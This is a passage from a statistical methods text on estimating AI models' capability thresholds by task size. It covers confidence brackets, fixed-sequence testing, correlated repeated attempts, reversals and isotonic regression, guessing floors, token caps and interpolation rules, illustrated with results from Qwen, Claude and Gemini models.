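| 64 | 0 to 13% | below | below |

The lower end of the confidence bracket is the largest tested size where that size and all smaller ones are above the level. The upper end is the smallest tested size where that size and all larger ones are below the level.

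For the 50% threshold, the upward pass goes through 4, 8 and 16 and stops at 32. The downward pass goes through 64 and 32 and stops at 16. The confidence bracket is "at least 16, below 32", the same as the bracket from the raw counts.

The 90% threshold is less certain. The upward pass accepts size 4, where the lower limit is 91%, but stops at size 8, where it is 83%. The downward pass reaches size 16, where the upper limit is 87%. The confidence bracket is therefore "at least 4, below 16", whereas the raw counts gave "at least 8, below 16". A single mistake at size 4 would have left the confidence bracket with no lower end.

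The proof that such a bracket contains the threshold with at least 95% confidence is short. Let $T$ be the threshold for level $q$, let $x$ be the largest tested size that does not exceed $T$, and let $y$ be the next tested size, so that $x \le T < y$. The true success rate at $x$ is at least $q$, by the definition of the threshold. If the curve is monotone, the true rate at $y$ is below $q$. The bracket can then miss $T$ in only two ways:

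- The lower end is too high. Since the upward pass skips no sizes, it must have accepted $y$, which means that the lower limit at $y$ was above $q$ although the true rate was below $q$. The probability of this is at most 2.5%.
- The upper end is too low. The downward pass must have accepted $x$, which means that the upper limit at $x$ was below $q$ although the true rate was at least $q$. The probability of this is also at most 2.5%.

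The two risks add up to at most 5%. If the threshold is below the smallest tested size, or at or above the largest, only one of the two mistakes is possible, so the bound still holds.

This procedure does not need stricter limits, however many sizes are tested. Testing many things at once usually does, because each test adds another chance of a false result. Here, a wrong bracket always requires a mistake at $x$ or $y$, even though the evaluator does not know which sizes those are. Statisticians call this method fixed-sequence testing.

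Stopping at the first failure is essential because otherwise a lucky result at a larger size can set the lower end too high. Suppose ten tested sizes all have true success rates just below 50%, and each gets 40 trials. If the evaluator takes the largest size whose interval lies above 50%, even if smaller sizes failed, the chance that at least one of the ten passes by luck is about 18%. If the evaluator works upward and stops at the first failure, the chance that the lower end is too high is 1.9%, because the first of the ten has to pass before any of the others can count.

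The proof adds the two risks without assuming that results at different sizes are independent, so an evaluator can build the 8-step tasks by extending the 4-step ones, as long as the trials within each size are independent. The proof uses monotonicity only for the lower end, so the upper end holds without it, as it does for a raw bracket.

Fixing the grid before the trials matters because, during bisection, earlier results decide which sizes come next. Then $x$ and $y$ are no longer fixed, and each added size brings a further risk of up to 2.5%. Four added sizes could in principle raise the total risk from 5% to 15%. To keep it at 5%, the evaluator can divide the 5% into six equal parts, one for each added size and two for the original grid, and use limits that each err at most 0.83% of the time. With 40 trials, the score needed to place a size above 50% rises only from 27 to 28. The evaluator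 can also choose the grid in a pilot and then compute the intervals from new trials only.

The 95% guarantee applies to each level separately, so an evaluator who reports both a 50% and a 90% bracket can be at least 90% confident that both are right.

The guarantee can make the bracket wider. If the true rates in the worked example equalled the observed ones, a repeat of the experiment would give the narrow 50% bracket, 16 to 32, about 63% of the time. Nearly all of the other repeats would give a correct but wider bracket, such as 16 to 64. The benefit is clearest for the model in the first section with a true rate of exactly 90% at size 8, whose confidence bracket is wrong 1.5% of the time, compared with 37% for its raw bracket.

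Confidence brackets can have one open end, just as raw ones can. The weaker model from the first section got 34, 30, 22, 9 and 0 correct. The raw counts put its 90% threshold below 4, but 34 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of 94%. The downward pass therefore stops there, and the evaluator can only say "below 8". For the 50% threshold, the score of 22 at size 16 is unclear, so the bracket is "at least 8, below 32".

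### Repeated attempts at the same instance

The intervals above require independent trials. One attempt at each of 40 randomly drawn instances meets this requirement, even if some instances are much harder than others, because every trial has the same overall chance of success. That chance is the model's average success rate over all instances of that size. Repeated attempts at the same instance are not independent, since a model that solves an instance once will probably solve it again.

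Suppose the evaluator makes $m$ attempts at each instance. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single result, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two attempts at the same instance. The total score on one instance then has a variance of

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho].$$

For independent trials, the variance would be $m\sigma^2$. The factor in brackets, which the previous section gave for problems that share a source, is the *design effect*. The term comes from survey research, where people from the same household or town tend to give similar answers. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative:

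$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

The correlation is the share of the variance that comes from differences between instances. It is 0 if the model has the same chance of success on every instance, so a repeat adds as much information as a new instance. It is 1 if the model always solves some instances and never solves the others, so repeats add no information.

If the 40 trials at each size were four attempts at each of 10 instances, with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be $1 + 3 \times 0.5 = 2.5$, and the 40 trials would be worth 16. A correlation of 0.5 is not extreme. For a model with an average rate of 75%, it could mean that the model solves about half of the instances more than nine times in ten. (This assumes that the chances follow a beta distribution, as they do in a simulation by Bowyer and colleagues.)

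The observed rates stay the same, but the intervals widen. At size 16, the model's 75% now counts as 12 out of 16, and the lower limit falls from 59% to 48%. At size 32, its 30% counts as 4.8 out of 16, and the upper limit rises from 47% to about 57%. (The beta formula for the Clopper–Pearson limits accepts fractions.) Both intervals now include 50%, so neither size is clearly above or below that level. Size 8 is still clearly above it, with a lower limit of about 72%, and size 64 is still clearly below it, with an upper limit of about 25%. The 50% bracket therefore widens from "at least 16, below 32" to "at least 8, below 64".

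The bracket for the 90% threshold widens more. A perfect score on 16 independent trials has a lower limit of only 79%, which does not establish 90% success even at size 4, so the bracket loses its lower end. At size 16, the upper limit rises to 93%, so the upper end moves from 16 to 32. The bracket therefore changes from "at least 4, below 16" to "below 32".

These adjusted intervals are approximate, since 16 equivalent trials do not follow the binomial distribution exactly. An evaluator who wants the full guarantee can choose one attempt per instance in advance and ignore the rest, but that leaves only ten trials per size. Eight successes in ten trials give a lower limit of 44%, which is too low to place a size above the 50% level.

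Miller warns against pooling repeated answers as if they were independent, and recommends averaging the attempts at each question and computing the standard error from those averages. Questions that share a source aren't independent either. On one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large. Miller's correction works well with hundreds of groups, but in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small tests with grouped questions, intervals based on it contained the true rate too rarely. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate performed properly at every test size.

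The correlation is also hard to estimate from few instances. If the model gets everything right at size 4, the results there contain no information about the correlation. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* tested whether a separate pilot can supply the estimate. The data included school mathematics problems in which many variants share one template. The repeats in those problems are variants of a template instead of attempts at one instance, but the arithmetic is the same.

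The average score on 100 problems varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so by the formula above, the second set gave about as much information as 13 independent problems. Intervals calculated as if all 100 were independent contained the true score only about half the time. Resampling whole templates from the same results raised this to 85%. The most successful method took the correlation from a pilot on other questions and multiplied the interval's width by the square root of the design effect. On the sets with several variants per template, the resulting intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time.

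An evaluator can therefore make repeated attempts at a modest number of extra instances beforehand and use the correlation measured on them. These instances should resemble those in the main test, because correlations differ greatly. The same study found a correlation of about 0.04 for programming tasks that shared a code repository.

Repeated attempts at each of the ten instances are much more useful if the goal is only to measure the success rate on those ten. They measure that rate precisely, but give little information about how the model would do on an eleventh. The rate on those ten is the benchmark accuracy described in the first section, and the rate over all similar instances is generalized accuracy. *New Report*, a summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of its February 2026 guidance, says that the usual interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy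 but valid for generalized accuracy. On a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A threshold meant to describe "16-step tasks" needs an interval for generalized accuracy.

The guidance also demonstrates mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. They give narrower intervals but require more assumptions. They also separate variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. For example, a group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of puzzles about tables and a set of logic questions. Compared with the logic questions, results were more consistent on any one table puzzle and differed more between puzzles. Repeated attempts would therefore add less information on the table puzzles, according to the design-effect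 formula.

### Covering the threshold or the whole range

Econometricians call a quantity *partially identified* when the data and the accepted assumptions narrow it to a range without determining its value. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) reviews three decades of work on such quantities. Researchers in this field first work out what range would remain with unlimited data, and then how much uncertainty a finite sample adds. For a capability threshold, the first is grid uncertainty and the second is sampling uncertainty.

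The *identified set* contains every value that would remain possible with unlimited data. If unlimited trials at the five sizes confirmed the observed rates, the identified set for the 50% threshold would be the whole numbers from 16 to 31, assuming the curve is monotone. Without that assumption, it would include almost every number below 32. A stronger assumption, such as a logistic curve, would shrink it to a single number. Molinari describes starting with the data alone and adding assumptions in stages, so that readers can see how much of the conclusion depends on each one.

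When the answer is a set, "95% confidence" can mean either that the interval contains the true value 95% of the time or that it contains the entire identified set 95% of the time. The first requirement is weaker, because an interval that contains the whole set also contains the true value. Stoye (2021) explains in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* that most of the literature has aimed for the weaker requirement since a 2004 paper by Imbens and Manski.

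A 95% confidence interval can often be shorter if it only has to contain the true value, rather than the whole set of values between the lower and upper bounds. Suppose the estimated bounds are far apart. If the true value sits at the lower bound, the interval can realistically miss it only because of an error at that end. The whole 5% risk can therefore go to one end, and extending each bound outward by 1.64 standard errors is enough. To contain the whole set, both ends must be right at once, so each gets half the risk and needs 1.96 standard errors.

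When the bounds are close together, errors at either end can exclude the true value, so extending each bound by 1.64 standard errors is no longer enough by itself. For independently estimated bounds, Stoye adds a second interval, which is the weighted average of the two bounds plus or minus 1.96 times the standard error of that average. The reported interval includes every value in either one.

If both ends of a bracket must be tested sizes, requiring it to contain only the threshold, rather than the whole identified set, does not directly make it shorter. Suppose the threshold is 20, so the identified set is 16 to 31. Any such bracket that contains 20 must start at 16 or lower and end at 32 or higher, so it also contains the rest of the set. A shorter interval is possible only when the ends can vary continuously, as in Stoye's setting.

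A similar saving is sometimes possible, though. Both mistakes in the proof are plausible only if the true rates at $x$ and $y are both close to the level. If the success rate falls steeply between $x$ and $y$, at most one of the mistakes is plausible, and limits that each err 5% of the time would still give a bracket with about 95% confidence. With 40 trials, the scores needed at the 50% level would relax from 27 and 13 to 26 and 14. But if the curve were flat, with both rates near 50%, the risk of a wrong bracket would be about 8%. The 2.5% limits are the safer choice because the evaluator does not know in advance which case applies, and the looser limits would not change either bracket in the worked example.

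Stoye is mainly concerned with a different danger, that the estimated lower bound can land above the estimated upper bound when an assumption behind the bounds is false. Many standard methods then return an empty interval or, worse, a very short one that looks precise. The stepwise bracket cannot fail this way. Its ends could meet or cross only if both passes accepted the same size, which would require one interval to lie both entirely above and entirely below the same level.

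Results that conflict with a falling curve make the stepwise bracket wider instead. If the scores at sizes 8 and 32 in the worked example were swapped, giving 40, 12, 30, 38 and 1 correct, the upward pass for the 50% threshold would stop at size 8 and the downward pass at size 32. The bracket would be "at least 4, below 64", and its ends would differ by a factor of 16, up from 2 in the original order.

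## Curves that rise, level off or are cut short

### Reversals

At the end of Verma's variable-tracking test, Qwen3-8B's accuracy stopped falling and rose slightly, from 9 of 30 trials at about 16,000 tokens to 10 of 30 at 28,000. That one extra correct answer leaves the stepwise procedure without an upper end.

| Tokens | Correct, out of 30 | 95% interval | Compared with 50% | Compared with 90% |
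|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30 | 88 to 100% | above | unclear |
| 16,000 | 9 | 15 to 49% | below | below |
| 28,000 | 10 | 17 to 53% | unclear | below |

For the 50% threshold, the downward pass starts at 28,000 tokens and stops there because the upper limit is 53%, which is above 50%. The confidence bracket is therefore "at least 2,000" with no upper end, although the model clearly got much worse. With 9 correct at 28,000 instead of 10, the bracket would have been "at least 2,000, below 16,000".

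Pooling the two longest lengths solves this. If the curve is monotone and the true rate at 28,000 is 50% or more, the true rate at 16,000 must be at least 50% too. All 60 trials would then have had at least an even chance of success, and a score of 19 or lower would come up only about 0.3% of the time. The upper limit for 19 out of 60 is about 45%, which rules out a 50% threshold at 28,000 or above. The evaluator can then move down to 16,000, where the upper limit of 49% rules out a threshold at 16,000 or above. (Strictly, only a claim about the success rate at 28,000 needs monotonicity here. A threshold of 28,000 requires 50% success at 16,000 by definition.)

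The resulting bracket, "at least 2,000, below 16,000", is only narrowly supported. If the model had got 10 right at 16,000 as well, the upper limit there would have been 53% and the bracket would have ended at 28,000. The result also calls for caution because the book has a single author and does not include the raw run records. Verma also tested 8,000 tokens but omitted the result because two summaries of the data disagreed about it. A clear result there would have narrowed the bracket from a factor of eight to a factor of four or two.

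An evaluator should decide whether to pool the results from the two lengths before seeing them. Someone who pools only after the results at 28,000 alone fail to give an upper end gets a second chance to find one. If the true success rate is exactly 50% at both lengths, this raises the chance of wrongly placing 28,000 below 50% from 2.1% to 3.0%.

Oron and Flournoy (2017), in *Centered Isotonic Regression*, describe a method from a 1988 paper by Morris that avoids this choice, because it uses the ordering at every size. They present it for doses, where the response rises, so the direction is reversed here. Let $s_j$ be the number correct at the $j$-th size and $X_j$ the number correct in a repeat of the test. For a candidate success rate $\theta$, the evaluator calculates

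$$G_j(\theta) = P(X_j < s_j) + P(X_j = s_j)\,G_{j-1}(\theta),$$

starting with $G_1(\theta) = P(X_1 \le s_1)$ at the smallest size. The upper limit at each size is the value of $\theta$ that makes $G_j$ equal to 2.5%. At the smallest size, this is the ordinary Clopper–Pearson limit. At larger sizes, it can be lower, because poor results at smaller sizes count as evidence too.

For Verma's data at 28,000 tokens and $\theta = 0.5$, the sum is 2.14% plus 2.80% of 2.14%, or 2.20%. That is under 2.5%, so the upper limit is below 50%, at about 49.5%, and the bracket again ends at 16,000. Morris proved that these limits miss the true value no more often than their stated error rate if the curve is monotone.

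The same reasoning works in the other direction for the lower end of the bracket, since good results at a large size are evidence of good performance at smaller ones. A perfect score in 30 trials has a lower limit of only 88%, so Qwen3-8B is not certified at 90% even at 2,000 tokens, and its 90% bracket is only "below 16,000". Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B made no errors at any length. Each model's 60 successes at the two longest lengths give a lower limit of 94% at 16,000, but 28,000 is the longest length tested, so the limit there stays at 88%. Their 90% thresholds are therefore "at least 16,000" with 95% confidence. At the 85% level that Verma uses as an example, their thresholds can still be reported as "at least 28,000".

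The *pool-adjacent-violators algorithm* applies pooling to a whole curve. Starting from the smallest size, the evaluator finds the first size with a higher success rate than the one before it and gives both sizes their average rate, weighted by the number of trials. If the next size has a rate above that average, it joins the pool. If the pool's average is then above the rate at the size just before it, that size joins too. This continues until the rates no longer rise with size. For Verma's data, the result is 100%, 31.7% and 31.7%. As Oron and Flournoy explain, this is the maximum-likelihood estimate: among sets of rates that never rise with size, no other makes the observed counts more probable.

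The algorithm removes any reversal, however large, so the evaluator has to look at the raw counts first. In the previous section's scrambled version of the worked example, the scores were 40, 12, 30, 38 and 1 out of 40. The algorithm pools the middle three into a rate of 67%, which suggests a 50% threshold of "at least 32, below 64". But the success rate at size 8, where 12 were correct, has an upper limit of 47%. If that result is sound, the threshold is below 8.

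### Noise, real dips and faulty tests

Small reversals are common where the curve is flat. If Qwen3-8B's true rate were the same at 16,000 and 28,000 tokens, it would do better at the longer length about 44% of the time. Oron and Flournoy simulated thousands of experiments with five evenly spaced doses and randomly drawn logistic curves. They compared two estimates that can differ only after a reversal or a tie. The two differed 49% of the time with 20 total observations and 37% of the time with 80. Reversals are rare where the curve is steep. If the true rates in the worked example equalled the observed ones, fewer than one experiment in 100 would contain one.

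An evaluator can often use the standard error of the difference to judge whether a reversal needs explaining. Qwen3-8B's rise from 9 to 10 correct is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of 12. The rise from 12 to 38 in the scrambled example is 65 points, with a standard error of 8, so chance is not a believable explanation. For rises between these two, the evaluator should run new trials at both sizes, because the original results were singled out for being unusual. For 80% power, detecting a true rise from 40% to 60% takes about 95 trials at each size, and detecting a rise from 45% to 55% takes about 390.

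Isolated failures cause a similar problem when there is only one trial at each size. Dai and Fan found that in 284 of their 296 counting records, the model succeeded again at some length above its first failure. The first failure is therefore a poor estimate of the threshold, and testing more lengths can only move it earlier. Dai and Fan instead fit two constant success rates, one above 50% for lengths up to a cut and one below 50% for lengths after it, and choose the cut that makes the record most likely. This pools results on a much larger scale. When they used only every fifth length, the fitted cut moved by a median of 2 items, while the first failure moved by a mean of 12.

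Some dips are too large to be noise. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked models whether evidence supported or refuted a claim, and hid the evidence in filler text of different lengths. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B did worse at 4,096 tokens than at 2,048, then partly recovered at 8,192. On one set of 4,000 claims, with the evidence in the middle of the prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 55% at 4,096 tokens and 69% at 16,384, a gap of more than ten standard errors. But all the filler came from one Wikipedia article about llamas, so the dip may be due as much to that text as to length.

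Accuracy can also vary in a regular pattern that the tested sizes miss. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) asked a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to count lists of multi-word items. At even lengths, about 65% to 78% of its answers were right. At odd lengths, its answers tended to be even, and for 11 items it answered "12" 85% of the time. Its 50% threshold is therefore below 11, but testing only even lengths would not reveal this. The worked example's grid of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 has the same weakness. Shifting some sizes to odd numbers, such as 15 and 33, guards against it without adding tests. It also makes sense to avoid round numbers in counting tests, because Dai and Fan found that models that have lost count often guess round values, which are correct by luck at a few lengths.

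An unusual success curve may also come from a flaw in the test. Verma first tried a retrieval test in which Qwen3-8B found every planted string 25% of the time when there were four strings, but 85% of the time when there were eight. More strings should not make the task easier. The program had placed more of the eight strings near the end of the prompt, where they were easier to find. Verma discarded the result and fixed the positions, after which the model found all four strings in every trial. An unusual curve is therefore a reason to check for such a difference between tasks before attributing the curve to the model.

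When several crossings are real, the threshold is by definition the first, and the evaluator should report the others too. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of 8-step tasks, 40% of 12-step tasks, 75% of 16-step tasks and 30% of 32-step tasks, and new trials confirm the dip. The 50% threshold is "at least 8, below 12", and the report should add that success is above 50% again at 16 steps and below it at 32. If a dip has a known cause, such as lower success on odd lengths, separate thresholds for odd and even lengths are more informative than a single one.

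### Ceilings below the target level

A model that fails 12% of even trivial tasks has no 90% threshold, because its success rate does not reach 90% at any size. Its curve levels off below 90% as tasks get smaller. The evaluator should report that the model did not reach 90% at any tested size. If the smallest tested size was 4 steps, reporting the threshold as "below 4" would be misleading, since it suggests that the model would reach 90% on 2-step tasks. To check whether it would, the evaluator can test the smallest size that the task allows. If success at size 1 is no better than at size 4, the curve has leveled off.

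A ceiling this close to 90% is easy to miss in raw counts. A model with a true success rate of 88% at size 4 has about a 47% chance of succeeding in at least 36 of 40 trials, which an evaluator going by the raw count would credit as 90% success. The evaluator would need roughly 1,900 trials to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 90%. Pooling doesn't help at the smallest size, because if success rates never rise with task size, a low rate on larger tasks is compatible with a high rate on smaller ones. An evaluator who can't run that many trials can still report the observed rate and its interval, and say that the test did not establish 90% success.

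A ceiling may come from the model, which might misread one instruction in eight or sometimes decline to answer. It may also come from the scoring. When Verma scored Qwen3-8B's mathematics answers by different rules, accuracy was 90.37% using the last number in each answer and 87.87% using the number after a required marker. The same answers therefore reach the 90% level under the first rule but not the second. Reading a sample of failures on the easiest tasks is the quickest way to find such problems. Failures caused by the model belong in its success rate, so the evaluator should not divide that rate by 0.88 to remove them. Failures on easy tasks can also distort a fitted curve at every level, including 50%.

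Impossible tasks create the most extreme ceiling, a success rate of zero. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size, including one in which pairs of characters must cross a river. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, points out that this puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the scorer counted every attempt at these sizes as a failure. Any threshold estimated from these scores would be below six pairs for every model. An evaluator can prevent this by using a conventional solver to check that every instance has a solution before testing.

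### Guessing floors

On multiple-choice tasks, a model can succeed without being able to do the task. If it truly solves a share $c$ of the instances and guesses evenly among $k$ options on the rest, its observed success rate is

$$p = c + \frac{1-c}{k}.$$

With four options, a chance-corrected rate of 50% corresponds to an observed rate of 62.5%, and 90% corresponds to 92.5%. An observed rate of 50% is a corrected rate of only one third, so an evaluator who uses it to find the 50% threshold will overestimate that threshold.

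| Answer format | Success by guessing | Observed rate for a corrected 50% | Observed rate for a corrected 90% | Fewest trials to certify a corrected 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer | about 0% | 50% | 90% | 36 |
| Ten options | 10% | 55% | 91% | 40 |
| Four options | 25% | 62.5% | 92.5% | 48 |
| Two options | 50% | 75% | 95% | 72 |

Correcting for guessing can change a bracket. In the worked example, 30 correct out of 40 at size 16 has an interval of 59% to 87%. If those had been four-option questions, the corrected 50% threshold would be a raw score of 62.5%, which is inside that interval, so the lower end of the 50% confidence bracket would fall from 16 to 8. With two-option questions, the uncorrected 50% threshold is meaningless, because a model that guesses every time never falls clearly below it.

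Guessing usually shows up as a curve that flattens near $1/k$ at large sizes, but the real floor can be higher. In the fact-checking test, guessing between "supports" and "refutes" would give 50%. On the set of 4,000 claims, Qwen3-8B scored 61% when given only the claim, without evidence, presumably because it had learned something about many of the subjects in training. An evaluator can measure this floor directly by removing the information that the task is supposed to require. With the evidence in the prompt, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell to 55% at 4,096 tokens, below its score without evidence, which suggests that the long prompt reduced its accuracy.

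Free answers scored by exact match leave very little room for guessing. Dai and Fan consider a model that has lost count and picks one of four plausible values, one of which is always right. It has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right at more than half of 49 consecutive lengths. This protection depends on scoring the whole answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash counted reliably up to a fitted limit of 367 when it had to give the whole number. When asked for only the last digit, it was right at 233 of 240 lengths up to 479, the longest tested. Many of its errors in whole-number answers for long sequences were exactly 100 too low, which leaves the last digit unchanged.

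### Token caps

If each step of a task takes about 20 tokens to write out, a model capped at 512 tokens can write about 25 steps. That model, and any other that uses as many tokens per step, may solve every 16-step task and no 32-step task, in which case the bracket "at least 16, below 32" reflects the token cap rather than the models' ability.

Verma's sweep of caps on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems mentioned earlier, shows how accuracy rises as fewer answers are cut off.

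| Cap, in tokens | Accuracy | Answers that hit the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

With a cap of 256 tokens, the model would seem to be almost exactly at the 50% level. On a sample of 512 problems, raising the cap to 1,024 turned 197 wrong answers into right ones and made none worse. Raising it again to 4,096 changed only 7 of 1,319 answers and corrected none. The larger caps also required little extra computation, since the average answer stayed near 290 tokens. Verma recommends raising the cap until hardly any answers reach it and accuracy stops improving. An answer that hits the cap can still be right. At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of answers finished, so at least a tenth of all answers must have reached the right number before the cap cut them off.

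GSM8K problems do not come in graded sizes, so this sweep cannot show a false threshold directly, but Dai and Fan's counting test can. With a cap of 128 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted in prose until it reached the cap in 400 of 460 replies to the version that asked for a plain number. Its fitted limits across four answer formats were between 39 and 65 items. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, its limit was between 320 and 424 items. When a scan ends because replies stop containing an answer, Dai and Fan report that the output budget ended it and exclude the result from their conclusions about counting.

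The evaluator must check for truncation at each task size separately, because a cap that leaves 4-step tasks untouched may cut off most 64-step ones, and an average over the whole test would hide the difference. Models that reason before they answer need particular care. With reasoning switched on and a total cap of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B on average spent all its tokens on reasoning and had none left for the answer, and it scored 8.4% on GSM8K. If truncation rises with size, the evaluator should double the cap and repeat the test around the bracket. If the threshold then rises, it was at least partly measuring the cap. An evaluator may still want a threshold under a particular cap because users will face the same limit, but the report must then state the cap along with the threshold.

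If a repeat is too expensive, the evaluator can still bound the result. Suppose that 20 of the 28 failures at size 32 in the worked example were truncated answers. Without a cap, the success rate could have been anywhere from 12 to 32 out of 40. To be safe, the evaluator should count truncated answers as failures when finding the lower end of the bracket and as successes when finding the upper end. Size 32 is then no longer clearly below 50%, so the upper end moves to 64 if the answers there finished. Otherwise, the bracket has no upper end.

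A collapse on long tasks can have causes other than truncation, as a dispute about *The Illusion of Thinking* shows. One of the paper's puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. With $N$ disks, the shortest solution has $2^N - 1$ moves. Lawsen estimates about 10 tokens per move, so a cap of 64,000 tokens leaves room for at most 12 disks, and models are bound to fail on larger puzzles. But Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed before 9 disks, long before they ran out of tokens. Lawsen attributes this to models choosing to cut long answers short, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models did very well, though there were too few trials for a firm conclusion. Writing a program is also a different task from listing the moves without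 a mistake, and the two can have different thresholds.

The position of the first mistake is better evidence. *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that with 8 disks, where the solution takes 255 moves, the first wrong move came after about 40. Neither a cap nor a decision to stop writing can explain an error that early. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the puzzle with a budget of 30,000 tokens and found no truncated answers, so the budget was not the main limit there either. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) split the solution into stages so that each reply was short, a check that suits any long task. If a model still fails at the same size when every reply fits easily within the cap, the failure has another cause.

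## Interpolating between two tested sizes

A bracket such as "at least 16, below 32" is hard to plot, and it doesn't show whether the model can be expected to finish a 20-step job. Interpolation gives a single number, but it requires an assumption about how the success rate falls between the two tested sizes, where there are no data.

### Straight lines on three scales

Suppose the observed success rate is $p_a$ at size $a$ and $p_b$ at the next tested size $b$, with the level $q$ between them. The simplest rule joins the two points with a straight line and reads off where it crosses $q$:

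$$n = a + (b-a)\,\frac{p_a - q}{p_a - p_b}.$$

Linear interpolation assumes that each extra step between two tested sizes lowers the success rate by the same number of percentage points. In the worked example, the rate falls from 75% at size 16 to 30% at size 32, or about 2.8 points per step, so it reaches 50% at size 24.9. The rate falls from 95% at size 8 to 75% at size 16, so it reaches 90% at size 10.0.

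On a doubling grid, it may be more natural to assume that every equal *proportional* increase in size costs the same number of points. The line is then straight against the logarithm of size:

$$n = a\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{(p_a-q)/(p_a-p_b)}.$$

This rule gives a 50% threshold of 23.5 and a 90% threshold of 9.5. Both are lower because it puts more of the fall near the smaller size.

The third rule also uses the logarithm of size, but replaces each success rate with its log-odds, $L(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

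$$n = a\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{(L(p_a)-L(q))/(L(p_a)-L(p_b))}.$$

The interpolation assumes that equal proportional increases in size divide the odds of success by the same factor. The odds are 3 to 1 at size 16 and 3 to 7 at size 32, so doubling the size divides them by seven. The result is a logistic curve, the same kind METR fits to its time-horizon data, but drawn through only two points.

| Straight line in | Assumption | 50% threshold | 90% threshold |
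|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Each step costs the same number of points | 24.9 | 10.0 |
| Log size | Each proportional increase costs the same number of points | 23.5 | 9.5 |
| Log-odds against log size | Each proportional increase divides the odds by the same factor | 23.7 | 10.6 |

Since the sizes are whole numbers, the 50% threshold would be 24 or 23 and the 90% threshold 10 or 9.

The log-odds rule needs a correction when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, because the log-odds of 100% and 0% are infinite. A common correction adds half a success and half a failure to each count. If the model had got 40 out of 40 at size 8, this would put the 90% threshold at 12.6. Adding a whole success and a whole failure instead would put it at 11.8 from the same results.

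The interpolated value also has sampling error. The straight line in size gives an estimate of 24.9 steps with a standard error of about 1.8, so a rough 95% interval runs from 21 to 28. This interval is narrower than the bracket only because the calculation assumes the straight line is correct. With 4,000 trials per size, it would shrink to about a third of a step on either side, no matter where in the bracket the true threshold was.

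The 90% value is less stable because it depends heavily on the two failures at size 8. With one failure there instead of two, the first rule gives 10.7. With three it gives 9.1, and with four it gives exactly 8. With five, the observed rate at size 8 is below 90%, so the crossing falls between sizes 4 and 8, at 7.2.

### Centred isotonic regression

The three rules need a success rate that falls from one size to the next. When the counts go up by chance, an evaluator can pool neighbouring sizes with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm described in the previous section, but pooling produces flat stretches. Suppose the model had got 40, 38, 19, 21 and 1 correct. The algorithm gives sizes 16 and 32 a shared rate of 50%, so the curve is flat between them and the 50% threshold has no single value.

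*Centred isotonic regression*, introduced by Oron and Flournoy, replaces each pool with a single point. The point's height is still the pooled rate, and its position is the average of the pooled sizes, weighted by the number of trials at each. In this example the point is at size 24, so the estimated 50% threshold is 24. The evaluator then connects the remaining points with straight lines. If a pool includes the smallest or largest tested size, a flat stretch extends the curve to that end of the grid.

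The method makes a larger difference when the pooled rate is just above the level. With 20 and 22 correct at sizes 16 and 32, the pooled rate is 52.5%. Ordinary isotonic regression keeps the curve at 52.5% until size 32, so it crosses the level at 33.6. With the centred version, the curve starts falling at size 24 and crosses at 26.0.

Oron and Flournoy justify the weights as a correction for the bias that a reversal creates. If the true rate falls as tasks get larger but the observed rate rises, the observed rate must be too low at the smaller size, too high at the larger size, or both. A suitable weighted average of the two observed rates removes this bias. The ideal weights depend on the variance of each observed rate, but the numbers of trials approximate them well when both rates are close to 50% or to each other. In Oron and Flournoy's simulations, centred isotonic regression had clearly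 smaller errors than ordinary isotonic regression in most realistic cases where the two differed.

When there are no reversals or ties, the method returns the original rates, so in the worked example it gives the same results as the straight line in size, 24.9 and 10.0.

Interpolating between pooled points can go wrong when the tested sizes are far apart and unevenly spaced. In Verma's long-context test, Qwen3-8B got 30, 9 and 10 out of 30 at about 2,000, 16,000 and 28,000 tokens. Pooling the last two gives a rate of 32% at 22,000 tokens, and the line from 2,000 tokens to that point crosses 50% at about 16,600. But the model was right only 30% of the time at 16,000, so the estimate falls outside the bracket of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Using the logarithm of length instead gives about 11,200, which is inside the bracket. Evaluators should always go back to the counts when an interpolated value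 falls outside the bracket.

Oron and Flournoy call estimates between tested doses (here, task sizes) "rather speculative" when there are few fixed doses and the curve is unknown, and straight-line interpolation "arguably the safest solution". They note that even with unlimited trials, the method can only recover the straight lines between the true rates at the tested sizes, not the curve itself.

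### What the agreement is worth

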